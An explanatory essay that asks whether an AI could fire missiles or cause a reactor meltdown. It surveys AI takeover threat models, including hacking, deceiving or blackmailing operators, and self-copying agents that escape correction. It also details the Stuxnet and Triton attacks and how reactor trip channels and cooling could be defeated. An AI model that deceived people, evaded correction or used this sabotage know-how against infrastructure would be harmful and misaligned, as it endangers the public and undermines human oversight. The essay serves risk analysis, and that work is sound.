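# Could an AI fire conventional missiles or melt down a nuclear reactor?

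## The two claims and the steps from computer access to physical harm

Computers run much of the machinery that can injure people in large numbers, such as power stations, chemical works, dams, aircraft and guided weapons. For more than a decade, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have argued that a capable enough AI system could seize such machinery through the computers that run it. Two versions of this argument concern very destructive machines other than nuclear weapons. The first is that an AI could fire conventional (non-nuclear) missiles. The second is that an AI could cause a meltdown at a nuclear power plant, in which the fuel in the reactor core overheats until it melts and radioactive material may escape. Some nuclear specialists doubt that any cyber attack could cause a meltdown.

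### Who makes the claims

Most authors mention these possibilities in a longer list of things a hostile AI might do, and few argue for them at length. The bluntest versions come from internet forums. One contributor argues that conventional weapons under an AI's control would be a more immediate danger than social or economic disruption, because they can destroy a city in a day. Another imagines an AI that hacks industrial sites, wrecks the equipment that reactors depend on and causes a thousand Fukushima-style meltdowns at once.

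Essays and campaign pages use more general terms. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, from a group that campaigns to halt AI development, warns that a superintelligent system could "directly control devices connected to the internet", such as cars, planes and autonomous weapons. 80,000 Hours' *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, from a charity that gives career advice, goes further and says a highly advanced AI could probably "systematically hack almost any system on Earth", especially as people automate crucial infrastructure. It cites as a precedent a 2016 hack that caused blackouts in Ukraine, though the physical effect of a blackout is temporary.

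AI companies have written a version of this concern into their rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the maker of ChatGPT handles dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber skills. A model crosses it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. The framework lists catastrophe from someone "hacking military or industrial systems" among the possible consequences. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the company was warning that coming models might assist industrial intrusions "aimed at real-world effects". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*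 (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a model named Astra, and *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named Astra OpenAI's first model at that level. However, the threshold covers only attacks on computer systems and sets no condition about what happens afterwards to a turbine, a reactor or a launcher.

Among academic works, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) comes closer to naming both kinds of target. It sorts several dozen AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what is acting. Plants and weapons fall mostly under "narrow AI", meaning systems that are highly skilled in one domain but lack general intelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger picture this as a computer virus that adapts itself to many kinds of hardware and tricks people into installing it. Two of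 their scenarios involve nuclear plants, but the AI doesn't operate the reactor in either. In one, hacked airliners crash into nuclear power stations (they count about 1,000 nuclear facilities worldwide). In the other, computerised industry collapses, and nuclear plants, spent-fuel stores, weapons systems and dams no longer get the intensive maintenance that keeps them safe.

Turchin and Denkenberger discuss drone swarms, an autonomous army that attacks after a mistaken command, and nuclear arsenals, where a virus would need to reach only a few control systems to threaten the world. Their section on military AI does not mention conventional missiles. They judge that a virus confined to one domain would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe, but that many viruses at once, or one that reached almost all computers, might cause a global catastrophe. They deliberately left out some targets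 to avoid giving terrorists ideas, so a target's absence from their list is weak evidence that they thought attacking it infeasible.

### Three routes to control, and who is acting

These authors often don't distinguish between three ways an AI could gain control of a weapon or a plant. The most familiar is hacking. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists hacking among the "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, since the AI could use it to steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* bases its argument on the number of AIs instead of their exceptional intelligence. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. These copies might take over people's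 weapons if they greatly outnumbered the humans working on cybersecurity and could coordinate with the AIs helping those humans. Karnofsky expects the hacking to work because he has a general impression that security holes are widespread, and his argument doesn't draw on the details of any particular weapon.

Alternatively, the owners could give an AI control of the machine. Karnofsky thinks that AIs in wide use might already be operating many drones and other military equipment by the time they turned against anyone, which would make hacking unnecessary. A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, disputes this for nuclear forces, arguing that the people who run them are conservative and would fear a hack. Its author expects an AI to take over a country first, ruling through human puppets, and so gain its nuclear arsenal. That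 objection is weaker for conventional arms, especially drones.

The remaining route is for an AI to get people to cause the harm. PauseAI describes an AI using fake messages, bank transfers or phone calls to make people its "limbs" without their knowledge, and imagines one starting a nuclear war by persuading one country that another is about to attack. Karnofsky adds that an AI could blackmail people or sincerely promise to treat them well later.

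The barriers an AI still has to overcome depend on its route. An AI that breaks in must get past all of them. An AI that already flies a drone has the owner's permission to steer it, and faces only the limits built into the drone and the people who watch it. An operator whom an AI has deceived can do things that no remote intruder can, such as turning a key or carrying a memory stick past a gate.

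Any of the routes could be used by a person with an AI or by an AI acting unasked. A relay that cuts the power to a motor works the same way whoever or whatever sent the command. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts: humans weaponising AI and humans losing control of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, makes nearly the same distinction between "misuse risks" and "accident risks", and OpenAI includes both in one category of harm, which it defines as arising "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". The two risks need different evidence. Misuse requires a capable system and a willing person, and there are many willing people. An unasked attack requires a capable system that pursues such an end by itself and escapes correction while it does. Axios reports that the 2026 International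 AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, but that is a much larger event than a single harmful intrusion, so the judgement does not settle whether an AI might attack one plant unasked.

### A pump, a tank and the computers around them

A system that pumps water into a tank has most of the main parts of the control systems at larger sites. A sensor measures the water level in the tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, reads the measurement many times a second, compares it with limits that engineers have set, and starts or stops the pump. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a control loop. An operator in the control room monitors the water level and the pump on a display, and can also use the display to send the PLC commands, such as starting the pump manually.

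The sensor, the PLC, the display and the network that joins them are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment. The office machines that handle mail and bills are information technology (IT). Most organisations want some connection between the two, since managers need to know how much water the plant has pumped. An intruder who has tricked an office worker into opening a malicious attachment will look for that connection. A firewall filters the traffic on it using rules, which people can get wrong. A one-way gateway, or data diode, is stricter because its hardware lets data leave the protected network but physically prevents any from entering. It protects only the link it sits on, so a contractor can bypass it by plugging a laptop into the network behind it.

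Other equipment protects the process when control fails. A safety system is separate from normal control and shuts the process down when a measured value passes a limit. On the tank, it might be a float switch near the rim that cuts power to the pump motor without using a computer. An interlock is a condition that must hold before a machine can operate. For example, the pump might be unable to start until a certain valve is open, or while a mechanic's padlock holds the breaker off. These protections help only to the extent that the devices are independent of one another. If the float switch is routed through the PLC that also runs the pump, one fault or one intruder could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

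### The six steps

A cyber-physical attack uses computers to try to cause a physical effect. It requires six steps, which are as follows for the tank.

1. Enter the organisation's network, for example through an office computer.
2. Cross to the control network, where the PLC and the operator display are.
3. Understand the process: which controller runs which pump, how fast the tank fills, what happens when it is full.
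4. Issue commands that matter, which the PLC accepts and which change what the pump does.
5. Defeat the protections and operators, including the float switch, the interlocks and the person who can walk over and pull the plug.
6. Sustain the effect until harm follows.

If an AI's owner has put it in charge of the pump, the first two steps are already done, and perhaps most of the third. The same steps also apply to a missile battery or a reactor, but the protections at the fifth step and the timescale at the sixth are different.

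An example with invented figures shows how an intruder can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Suppose the tank is 4 metres tall with a floor area of 10 square metres, and the PLC's program keeps the water from rising above 3 metres. The pump adds 0.5 cubic metres a minute and the town draws off 0.3, so the level rises 2 centimetres a minute while the pump runs. With the water at 3 metres, an intruder orders the pump to start, and the PLC accepts the command. On its next cycle, a fraction of a second later, the program finds the level at its upper limit and stops the pump, so the water hardly rises.

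Suppose the intruder can also keep the program from stepping in. The water is still a metre below the rim, so the pump needs 50 minutes to make it overflow. An alarm at 3.2 metres sounds after 10 minutes, and somebody goes to switch the pump off. If the intruder has also falsified the display, no alarm sounds, but the float switch at 3.5 metres still cuts the motor after 25 minutes, because the rising water lifts it and no network message can hold it down. Only an intruder who gets past the program, the display and the switch can cause an overflow. The harm then depends on the contents, since clean water would leave a wet floor but acid could burn someone badly.

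The answer depends on the figures used. A smaller tank fills faster, and at a site with no float switch and nobody on duty at night, an intruder would have the full 50 minutes undisturbed.

### The case for Military AI Cyber Agents

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes how an AI could cause large-scale damage, which most of the essays don't explain. It defines a MAICA as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and executes cyber operations. Dubber and Lazar say that AI safety researchers have been vague about how a misaligned AI would do this, and that ethicists of military AI have focused too narrowly on physical weapons.

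Dubber and Lazar's argument for feasibility follows the Cyber Kill Chain, a seven-stage model of an attack developed by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. For each of the first six stages (reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, and command and control), they cite AI tools or documented uses, including language models that map an organisation from public data, generators of exploit code, phishing emails that pass spam filters, and malware that rewrites itself to avoid recognition. In the seventh stage, "actions on objectives", the attacker carries out its goal, and they concede that autonomous decision-making there is the weakest link. In 2025 they described a reliable planning module as "a technical possibility", not yet a fact, and knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete MAICA. Models have improved a good deal since, as OpenAI's rating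 of Astra indicates, so the objection that AI cannot carry out the stages in sequence is weaker now.

A different objection has held up better. Of the six steps above, the first six stages of the kill chain cover entry to the network and perhaps the crossing to the control side. Understanding the process, issuing commands that matter, defeating the protections and sustaining the effect all fall within the seventh stage, which the paper's worked example does not break down into steps. In that example, a state tells a MAICA to disrupt an election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission, learns from stolen documents that officials print the polling rolls a week before the vote, and wipes the servers and backups eight days before the vote. Deleting the data is itself the harm, so the agent does not have to cause any physical effect. The printed rolls would be the only physical obstacle,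 and the agent avoids them by acting before they are printed.

Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why a state might build a MAICA. First, states already regard attacks on infrastructure as a tool of coercion, so they would probably aim a MAICA at electricity, fuel and water. Second, a MAICA could serve as a "cyber dead hand", retaliating automatically after an enemy had destroyed the government or cut it off from the network. This would appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear forces. They expect both motives to push states into deploying these agents before testing them fully. An agent that had escaped and copied itself across many networks would be very hard to remove, since defenders would have to find every fragment. This blurs the distinction between misuse and loss of control, because a government could deploy an agent as a weapon and then lose control of it.

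Copying an AI increases the number of sites it can attack more than how far it can get at each one. A thousand copies can try a thousand sites, some of which will be badly defended, but the copies attacking a given plant still have to get past the same float switch.

The paper's answer to the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle is similarly limited, because it is a fair reply about moving through networks but not about controlling physical equipment. The paper argues that network traffic follows well-specified protocols and is labelled, so an agent in cyberspace avoids the ambiguity a robot faces on a battlefield. It cites WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple worms that did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. But the worms did their damage mainly by disabling computers and disrupting the business that relied on them, and the labels on a packet don't show how high the water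 is or what is downstream of a valve.

On missiles, Dubber and Lazar come close to agreeing with the sceptics. A physical weapon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so they consider a single rogue platform "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe. Even for strategic weapons, they think physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm. They do not discuss reactors as targets.

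Dubber and Lazar argue that an international ban would not be enough, because code leaks and states could not verify compliance. They propose instead that governments keep such tools away from proxy groups, that researchers develop ways to detect and disable the agents, and that infrastructure operators divide their networks into segments and keep manual overrides and analogue fail-safes. Segmentation acts at the second of the six steps, and overrides and fail-safes act at the fifth. They acknowledge that this is old advice, and say that operators have often not followed it because of the cost or because they trusted their outer defences.

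## Two attacks that reached industrial controllers: Stuxnet and Triton

Stuxnet and Triton are two of the best-documented attacks to reach the controllers of a real plant. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, reprogrammed PLCs to wreck machines at an Iranian uranium plant, and it probably broke hundreds of them. Triton, also called Trisis, reached the safety system of a Saudi refinery in 2017 and caused emergency shutdowns but no explosion or injuries. Dubber and Lazar compress most of what made these attacks difficult into a single last stage.

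### Stuxnet at Natanz

The plant near the Iranian city of Natanz enriches uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Workers feed uranium hexafluoride, a gas, into centrifuges that spin about a thousand times a second and separate the heavier isotope from the lighter one. Unlike a nuclear reactor, the plant has no chain reaction and no core to melt, so the main loss from a broken centrifuge is the machine itself. Iran also has a power reactor, and ITPro's *Researchers make Stuxnet breakthrough* reported that Iranian officials said they had found infections on workers' computers there and fended off the attacks.

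The centrifuges at Natanz were fragile before the attack. Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist, analyzed the malware and compared it with photographs and film from inside the plant. His report, *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), describes the IR-1 centrifuges as an obsolete European design that Iran never ran reliably, though it could build them faster than they broke. Iran connected the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and added a protection system that closed valves around a failing centrifuge while the others kept running.

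The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so someone had to bring in the first version of Stuxnet, which dates from 2007 or earlier. Langner thinks it travelled on a memory stick or on one of the portable computers that engineers use to program PLCs. In 2009, the attackers released a version that copied itself across local networks and from one memory stick to the next, perhaps because they had lost direct access to the people who entered the plant. In a February 2011 dossier, the security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Langner believes that contractors then carried the malware into the plant. They had permission to connect their laptops to the plant's most critical systems, and their security was far weaker than the plant's.

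Nobody had to steer Stuxnet once it was inside a plant. Symantec says the computers that programmed the PLCs probably couldn't send messages out, so the attackers put everything needed for the sabotage into the malware itself. Iran blocked the connection to the attackers' servers in August 2010, and Langner found that the attackers had no way to call off the attack on PLCs that were already infected. An attack can therefore run on its own inside an isolated plant without any AI, if the attackers plan all of it beforehand.

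By late September 2010, Stuxnet had infected roughly 100,000 computers, about 60% of them in Iran, but its sabotage code targeted a very specific kind of site. *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* (Albright and Stricker, 2010) reported Symantec's finding that the code looked for frequency converters, which set the speed of electric motors, from two particular makers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. Many kinds of factories use frequency converters, so the speeds in the code are better evidence that the target was the Natanz enrichment plant. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) found that the speed the code treats as normal almost exactly matches that of the IR-1, the centrifuge used at Natanz, and that the highest speed is close to the point at which the IR-1's aluminium rotor would fly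 apart. However, the paper could not confirm that Natanz used either make of converter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which regularly inspected the plant, did not know which converters it had, so if Natanz was the target, the attackers knew things about its equipment that the inspectors did not.

### Two attacks and two kinds of false reading

Stuxnet contained two separate attacks, which popular accounts often merge. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates the earlier one to late 2007 and says that it closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. Gas kept flowing into these cascades but could no longer leave, so the pressure rose and strained the rotors. Before closing the valves, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it replayed in a loop throughout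 the attack. The operators' displays and the software alarms both received the recording, so nothing seemed wrong.

The attack of 2009 changed the speed of the rotors instead. It ran them well above normal speed for fifteen minutes, then about a month later slowed them down and brought them back up over most of an hour. Slowing a rotor can also break it, because it vibrates at certain speeds on the way down and again on the way up. Langner found that Stuxnet suspended the PLC's own program during this attack, rather than replaying recorded readings as many publications say. That program normally refreshes the figures that a display reads from the PLC's memory, so the figures stayed as they were before the attack. Since the speed of a centrifuge hardly changes in normal running, an operator would have had no reason to distrust a frozen number. Langner could not establish which displays at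 Natanz, if any, showed rotor speed.

The two attacks also differed at the fifth of the six steps, defeating the protections and operators. The valve attack took over the protection system. The speed attack switched off the converters' warnings but left the protection system running, although the attackers already had code that could have disabled it. When a rotor broke, the system could still isolate that centrifuge, and if many broke, it could remove the gas from the cascade. Langner infers that the attackers wanted to wear out the centrifuges gradually, because destroying hundreds at once would have led Iran's engineers to the cause.

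Albright and colleagues calculated that the motors sped up too slowly to reach the highest speed in fifteen minutes, though the rotors may well have broken before reaching that speed. The sixth step, sustaining the effect until it caused harm, meant repeating the attack for months without anyone noticing. Langner suspects that staff could have heard something was wrong if they had taken off their ear protectors while 164 centrifuges slowed down together.

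### How much damage Stuxnet did

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, according to an estimate based on IAEA inspection reports. *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) describes IAEA camera footage of workers hauling away crates of broken equipment over about six months. But IR-1 centrifuges often broke in normal use. *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, from the United States Institute of Peace, puts their usual failure rate at about 10% a year. With 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak, Iran would have expected to lose at most about 430 in six months, so normal failures don't account for between 550 and 1,000 of the replacements.

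Stuxnet is the most likely explanation, though the evidence is indirect. Langner says no information exists on how many PLCs it infected, and that something else could in theory have caused the problems. Albright and colleagues considered whether a batch of badly made centrifuges was to blame, but this would not explain why they ran for so long before failing. Iran's statements conflict. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of the country's atomic energy organisation said his staff had caught the malware before it could do harm.

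Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ more widely. US officials claimed eighteen months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in *Inquiries Journal*, and Langner estimates two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), one of her reasons is that Stuxnet exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise not have found. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, quoted by the Cato Institute, a US think tank, concluded that Stuxnet slowed the rate of enrichment only temporarily. Cato adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013.

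A growing stockpile doesn't rule out a delay, since Iran might have produced more without the attack. Albright and colleagues noted that the centrifuges were producing far less than their designers intended. But output rose while the centrifuges were breaking, and by the summer of 2010 Iran had about 5,000 spares for the 4,000 or so it was running. These figures fit a setback of months better than one of two years.

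### The effort behind Stuxnet

Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers may have needed about six months to build and test Stuxnet, or two and a half to five person-years. The estimate leaves out managers and testers, and Symantec calls the scenario behind it speculation based on the malware's features. The estimate is probably too low for the whole campaign, because the valve attack was already active about a year and a half before June 2009, the date of the earliest sample in Symantec's timeline.

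The attackers needed more than the code. Engineers configure every PLC for its own job, so the attackers needed the plant's design documents, which an insider or an earlier piece of malware may have stolen. They used two stolen digital certificates to pass the malware off as trusted software, and Symantec thinks someone may have walked into the offices of two companies to get them. They also needed a copy of the control equipment to test the code on. Langner argues that they must also have had a working cascade filled with uranium hexafluoride, because changes in pressure and speed affect an empty centrifuge completely differently.

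This knowledge could also go out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade, which would have made the valve attack useless. Langner concludes that Stuxnet required the resources of a state, especially for intelligence, infiltration and testing.

### Triton at a Saudi refinery

On the evening of 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems activated at the Petro Rabigh refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The engineers on the weekend shift did not know that an intruder had triggered them, according to a report relayed by Threatpost. US prosecutors have not named the refinery, but Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that others had already identified it as Petro Rabigh. Fortune (2022) reported that the refinery's work involved sulphur, which can cause an explosion if operators don't control it properly.

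The intruders had put malware on the refinery's safety controllers, industrial computers that monitor values such as pressure and temperature and do the same job as the float switch on the water tank. Disabling the float switch has no visible effect at first, because the PLC keeps the water at its usual level. But the next fault, or a second command from the intruder, could then make the tank overflow. A safety controller is a more attractive target than a float switch because it runs a program, which an intruder may be able to change remotely.

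An intruder who triggers a safety system unnecessarily therefore stops the plant, which costs money but is usually safe. Preventing the system from acting when it should is more dangerous, because it leaves the plant without the equipment that would have contained an accident. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, the US government's analysis of the malware, warns that this kind of interference could have physical consequences. CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, describes Triton as the first attack to target safety controllers.

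Drawing on their company's work for the victims, Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) found in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the intruders entered through the office network and spent almost a year in the refinery's networks before reaching the computer from which engineers program the safety controllers. The intruders used dozens of tools, both public and custom, and worked on the controllers outside normal hours, when fewer people were there to respond to an alarm. They also gained a foothold in the normal control system but did not use it to study how the plant worked or to change anything, so they had barely begun the third step, understanding the process.

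A key-operated switch on each safety controller should have stopped the intruders at the fourth step, issuing commands that matter. Staff turn the switch by hand, and according to Cisco, the controller accepts a new program only when the switch is in program mode, not run mode. Someone at the refinery had left it in program mode while the plant was operating. If it had been in run mode, the intruders could still have reached the same computer and sent the same files, but could not have changed the controllers' program.

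The controllers' own error checking eventually stopped the intruders. The new code failed a validation check, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), and the safety system responded with a safe shutdown. Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* reports the manufacturer's finding that two controllers went into a failed-safe state, in which a controller that detects a fault in itself stops the process. The refinery investigated the shutdown and found the malware. The attack thus failed at the fifth step, largely because of this design. However, the intruders were still refining their code, and a version without the fault might have stayed on the controllers unnoticed.

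The published evidence supports a more cautious claim about Triton than Robert Lee's. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people", as SecurityWeek reported. FireEye, which responded to the incident, judged with moderate confidence that the intruders were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident, according to Israel Defense's *New Malware Caused Operational Disruption to Critical Infrastructure in Mideast*. The intruders could have hurt people only if the process also became dangerous, either through further commands or through a fault while the protection was off. Miller and colleagues found no sign that the intruders had used their access to prepare such commands.

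### Who was behind Triton, and what it took

Physics Today reports a widespread belief that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges over Triton in March 2022 against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, and unnamed co-conspirators. The indictment alleges that they designed the malware to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to run normally. No court has tested these allegations. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), a joint advisory by three US agencies, also attributes the campaign to hackers working for the Russian state.

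The size of the team is unknown. The indictment dates the hacking to between May and September 2017, but Miller and colleagues' account implies that the intruders arrived well before then, and some of their tools go back to 2014. A small team working for two years or more would fit these facts. The intruders exploited a flaw in the safety controllers that the manufacturer didn't know about, so they needed detailed knowledge of the controllers and had to have one, or its software, to study. Cisco found the network address of the refinery's safety controller written into the malware, so the intruders also knew the address in advance. The indictment doesn't describe any equivalent of the uranium-filled test cascade, and nothing that Miller and colleagues recovered points to a test plant.

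Attackers have so far had difficulty using Triton elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found the same group inside a second industrial site and reported new intrusion tools there, but no damage. According to the indictment, the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and failed to break into the company that owned them. The nuclear power industry uses the same family of controllers (Kaspersky, 2017), but a reactor has other protections as well. Engineers also set up each safety system for its own process, so the intruders would have to work out what disabling it would do at each new site.

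### What software skill could replace

Very capable software, such as an advanced AI model, could save an attacker most of the programming effort. The five to ten developers in Symantec's estimate mainly wrote and tested code. Many of the Triton group's custom tools did the same job as public ones and differed mainly in avoiding antivirus programs. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes Langner's prediction that experts would package attacks on controllers into point-and-click tools, after which the skill needed to use them would "drop dramatically". An AI model that can write the code could have a similar effect, and researchers have begun to test models on industrial controllers.

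AI software would probably save less of the time these attacks took. The Triton intruders spent part of their year on work that a faster programmer could have shortened, but they also limited their activity to avoid discovery. To stay hidden, Stuxnet waited about a month between changes to the centrifuges' speed. An AI agent that rushed through the same steps would leave more traces in a shorter time for defenders to notice.

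If a plant's documents are on a computer that the attacker can reach, a capable model could find them, read thousands of pages and work out which valve matters much faster than a human team. Those files would leave out drawings that exist only on paper and any rewiring that a mechanic did without telling anyone. Langner says that Stuxnet's attackers could not have learned what they needed about Natanz from its network traffic and computer settings alone. He expects ordinary infrastructure to be easier, because power stations and chemical plants around the world use similar products from a handful of suppliers. An attacker who didn't mind failing at some of them could manage with less knowledge of each. That argument is reasonable for disruption, but weaker for an attack that has to get past a particular plant's protections, where the differences between sites matter most.

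Attackers would find it harder to do without copies of the equipment. A simulation can show how a PLC will respond to a command, and a good enough model of the physics can predict part of what follows. But somebody has to check the simulation against a real machine, because the attackers may not know which details they have left out. The attackers behind Triton evidently understood the safety controllers well, but their code triggered a check that shut down the refinery and exposed them. Better software might have caught the error, and so might a test on an exact copy of the refinery's controllers.

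Physical access is the hardest part of such an attack for software to replace. Someone carried Stuxnet into Natanz, most likely without knowing it. An AI could try to trick a contractor into doing the same, but it would still need someone with the right pass to make that mistake. At the refinery, nobody had to turn the controller's key on site because staff had already left it in the program position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security later advised operators to remove the key, store it securely and set their displays to raise an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode.

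## What keeps a reactor core from melting, and how plant computers are protected

When the safety system tripped at the Saudi refinery, the shutdown left the plant safe. But a nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction stops. If nothing carries that heat away, the core can melt hours after a successful shutdown. Anyone trying to cause a meltdown through computers would therefore need to stop the cooling and keep it stopped.

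### Heat after shutdown

The most common type of power reactor is the pressurised water reactor. Its pumps push water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps the water liquid at around 300°C. The hot water then flows through tubes in large vessels called steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. The steam drives a turbine. A large reactor of this type produces about 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, and about a third of that becomes electricity.

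The heat comes from a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more uranium atoms. Electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. Cutting the current drops the rods into the core within a few seconds, which stops the chain reaction. Engineers call this a reactor trip, or scram. A trip needs no power, so an intruder who cuts power to the electromagnets only shuts the reactor down.

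The split atoms leave radioactive fragments in the fuel, and these go on decaying and giving off heat, which nobody can switch off. Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximate formula for this decay heat in 1948:

P = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Suppose a reactor has run at 3,000 MW for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds. An hour after shutdown, the two terms in the brackets are 0.1944 and 0.0316, a difference of 0.1628. Multiplying by 0.0622 gives about 1% of full power, or 30 MW. After a day, the same calculation gives 13 MW.

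Plants usually remove this heat by boiling water. Turning a kilogram of water at 100°C into steam at atmospheric pressure takes about 2.26 million joules, so 30 MW boils off about 13 kilograms a second.

| Time after shutdown | Decay heat | Water boiled off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 MW | 48 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 13 MW | 21 tonnes an hour |
| 1 week | 7 MW | 11 tonnes an hour |
| 1 month | 4 MW | 6 tonnes an hour |

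Other textbook figures put the heat after an hour nearer 1.5% of full power, or 45 MW. Either way, removing it takes a modest amount of water. The formula gives about 700 tonnes for the first day, less than a third of an Olympic swimming pool, and one fire engine can pump 48 tonnes an hour. Getting the water in is harder, because a fire pump can't push water into a steam generator at normal working pressure. Operators must first open valves to let the steam out.

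If nobody replaces the water, its level eventually falls below the top of the fuel. The metal tubes that hold the fuel then overheat and react with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat, and the core starts to melt. In a large pressurised water reactor, this can begin within a few hours if all cooling stops at once.

The plant has several ways to keep the core from melting. If the normal pumps stop, auxiliary pumps supply water to the steam generators. Most run on electricity, but many plants have one that runs on steam produced by the decay heat. Other pumps can inject water directly into the reactor. Electricity comes from the grid or, if the grid fails, from diesel generators on the site, while batteries keep the instruments and some controls working. The reactor sits inside the containment, a thick, sealed building meant to hold in radioactive material if the core melts anyway.

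### What failed at Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, a fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped the pumps that fed water to the steam generators, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, so when the light went out, the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back their flow because a reading from another instrument led them to think that the reactor had too much water. The leak continued for more than two hours, until someone closed a second valve on the same pipe. By then much of the core was out of the water, and about half of it melted. The containment kept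 in most of the radioactive material.

In the Three Mile Island accident, a misleading reading led the operators to turn down emergency cooling that was working. An intruder who falsified the displays, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, might provoke the same mistake. This would be harder today because plants have added instruments that directly show the position of relief valves and have trained operators to compare several readings. The intruder would need to falsify a consistent set of readings for hours.

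The meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 followed a loss of electricity. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, the three running reactors shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the generators and the switchgear that distributed their power. Engineers call the loss of both the grid and the generators a station blackout. Two of the three reactors also lost their batteries. One core began to melt within hours. Steam-driven pumps cooled the other two for one to three days, and those cores melted after the pumps stopped.

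The Fukushima reactors were boiling water reactors, in which the core makes the steam for the turbine directly. Pressurised water reactors depend on electricity in much the same way. During a blackout, a steam-driven pump can keep supplying water to their steam generators. The batteries that power the pump's controls typically last several hours, after which workers may have to run it by hand. Since Fukushima, US plants have also kept portable pumps and generators on site.

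In both accidents the control rods went in, and decay heat damaged the fuel. An attack that kept the reactor from shutting down would make it much harder to cool, but an attacker who could stop all the cooling would not need to prevent the shutdown.

### Four channels and two votes

A reactor's protection system shuts it down when a measurement, such as the pressure, passes a limit. Many plants use four separate channels for each measurement, each with its own sensor and electronics. The system shuts down the reactor when at least two channels show a value past the limit, which engineers call two-out-of-four voting. This means a single failed sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

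To block a trip, an intruder has to silence three of the four channels, because any two working channels can cause one. Causing a needless trip is easier, since it takes only two false readings. If technicians have taken one channel out of service for testing and the system needs two of the other three to trip, silencing two is enough to block it.

Silencing three pressure channels would often still not be enough. A serious fault usually changes several measurements, such as temperature and the number of neutrons, each with its own channels. Operators can also trip the reactor with a switch that cuts the current to the rods directly. In a pressurised water reactor, power also tends to fall by itself as the water in the core gets hotter. Hotter water is less dense, so it slows fewer neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium best.

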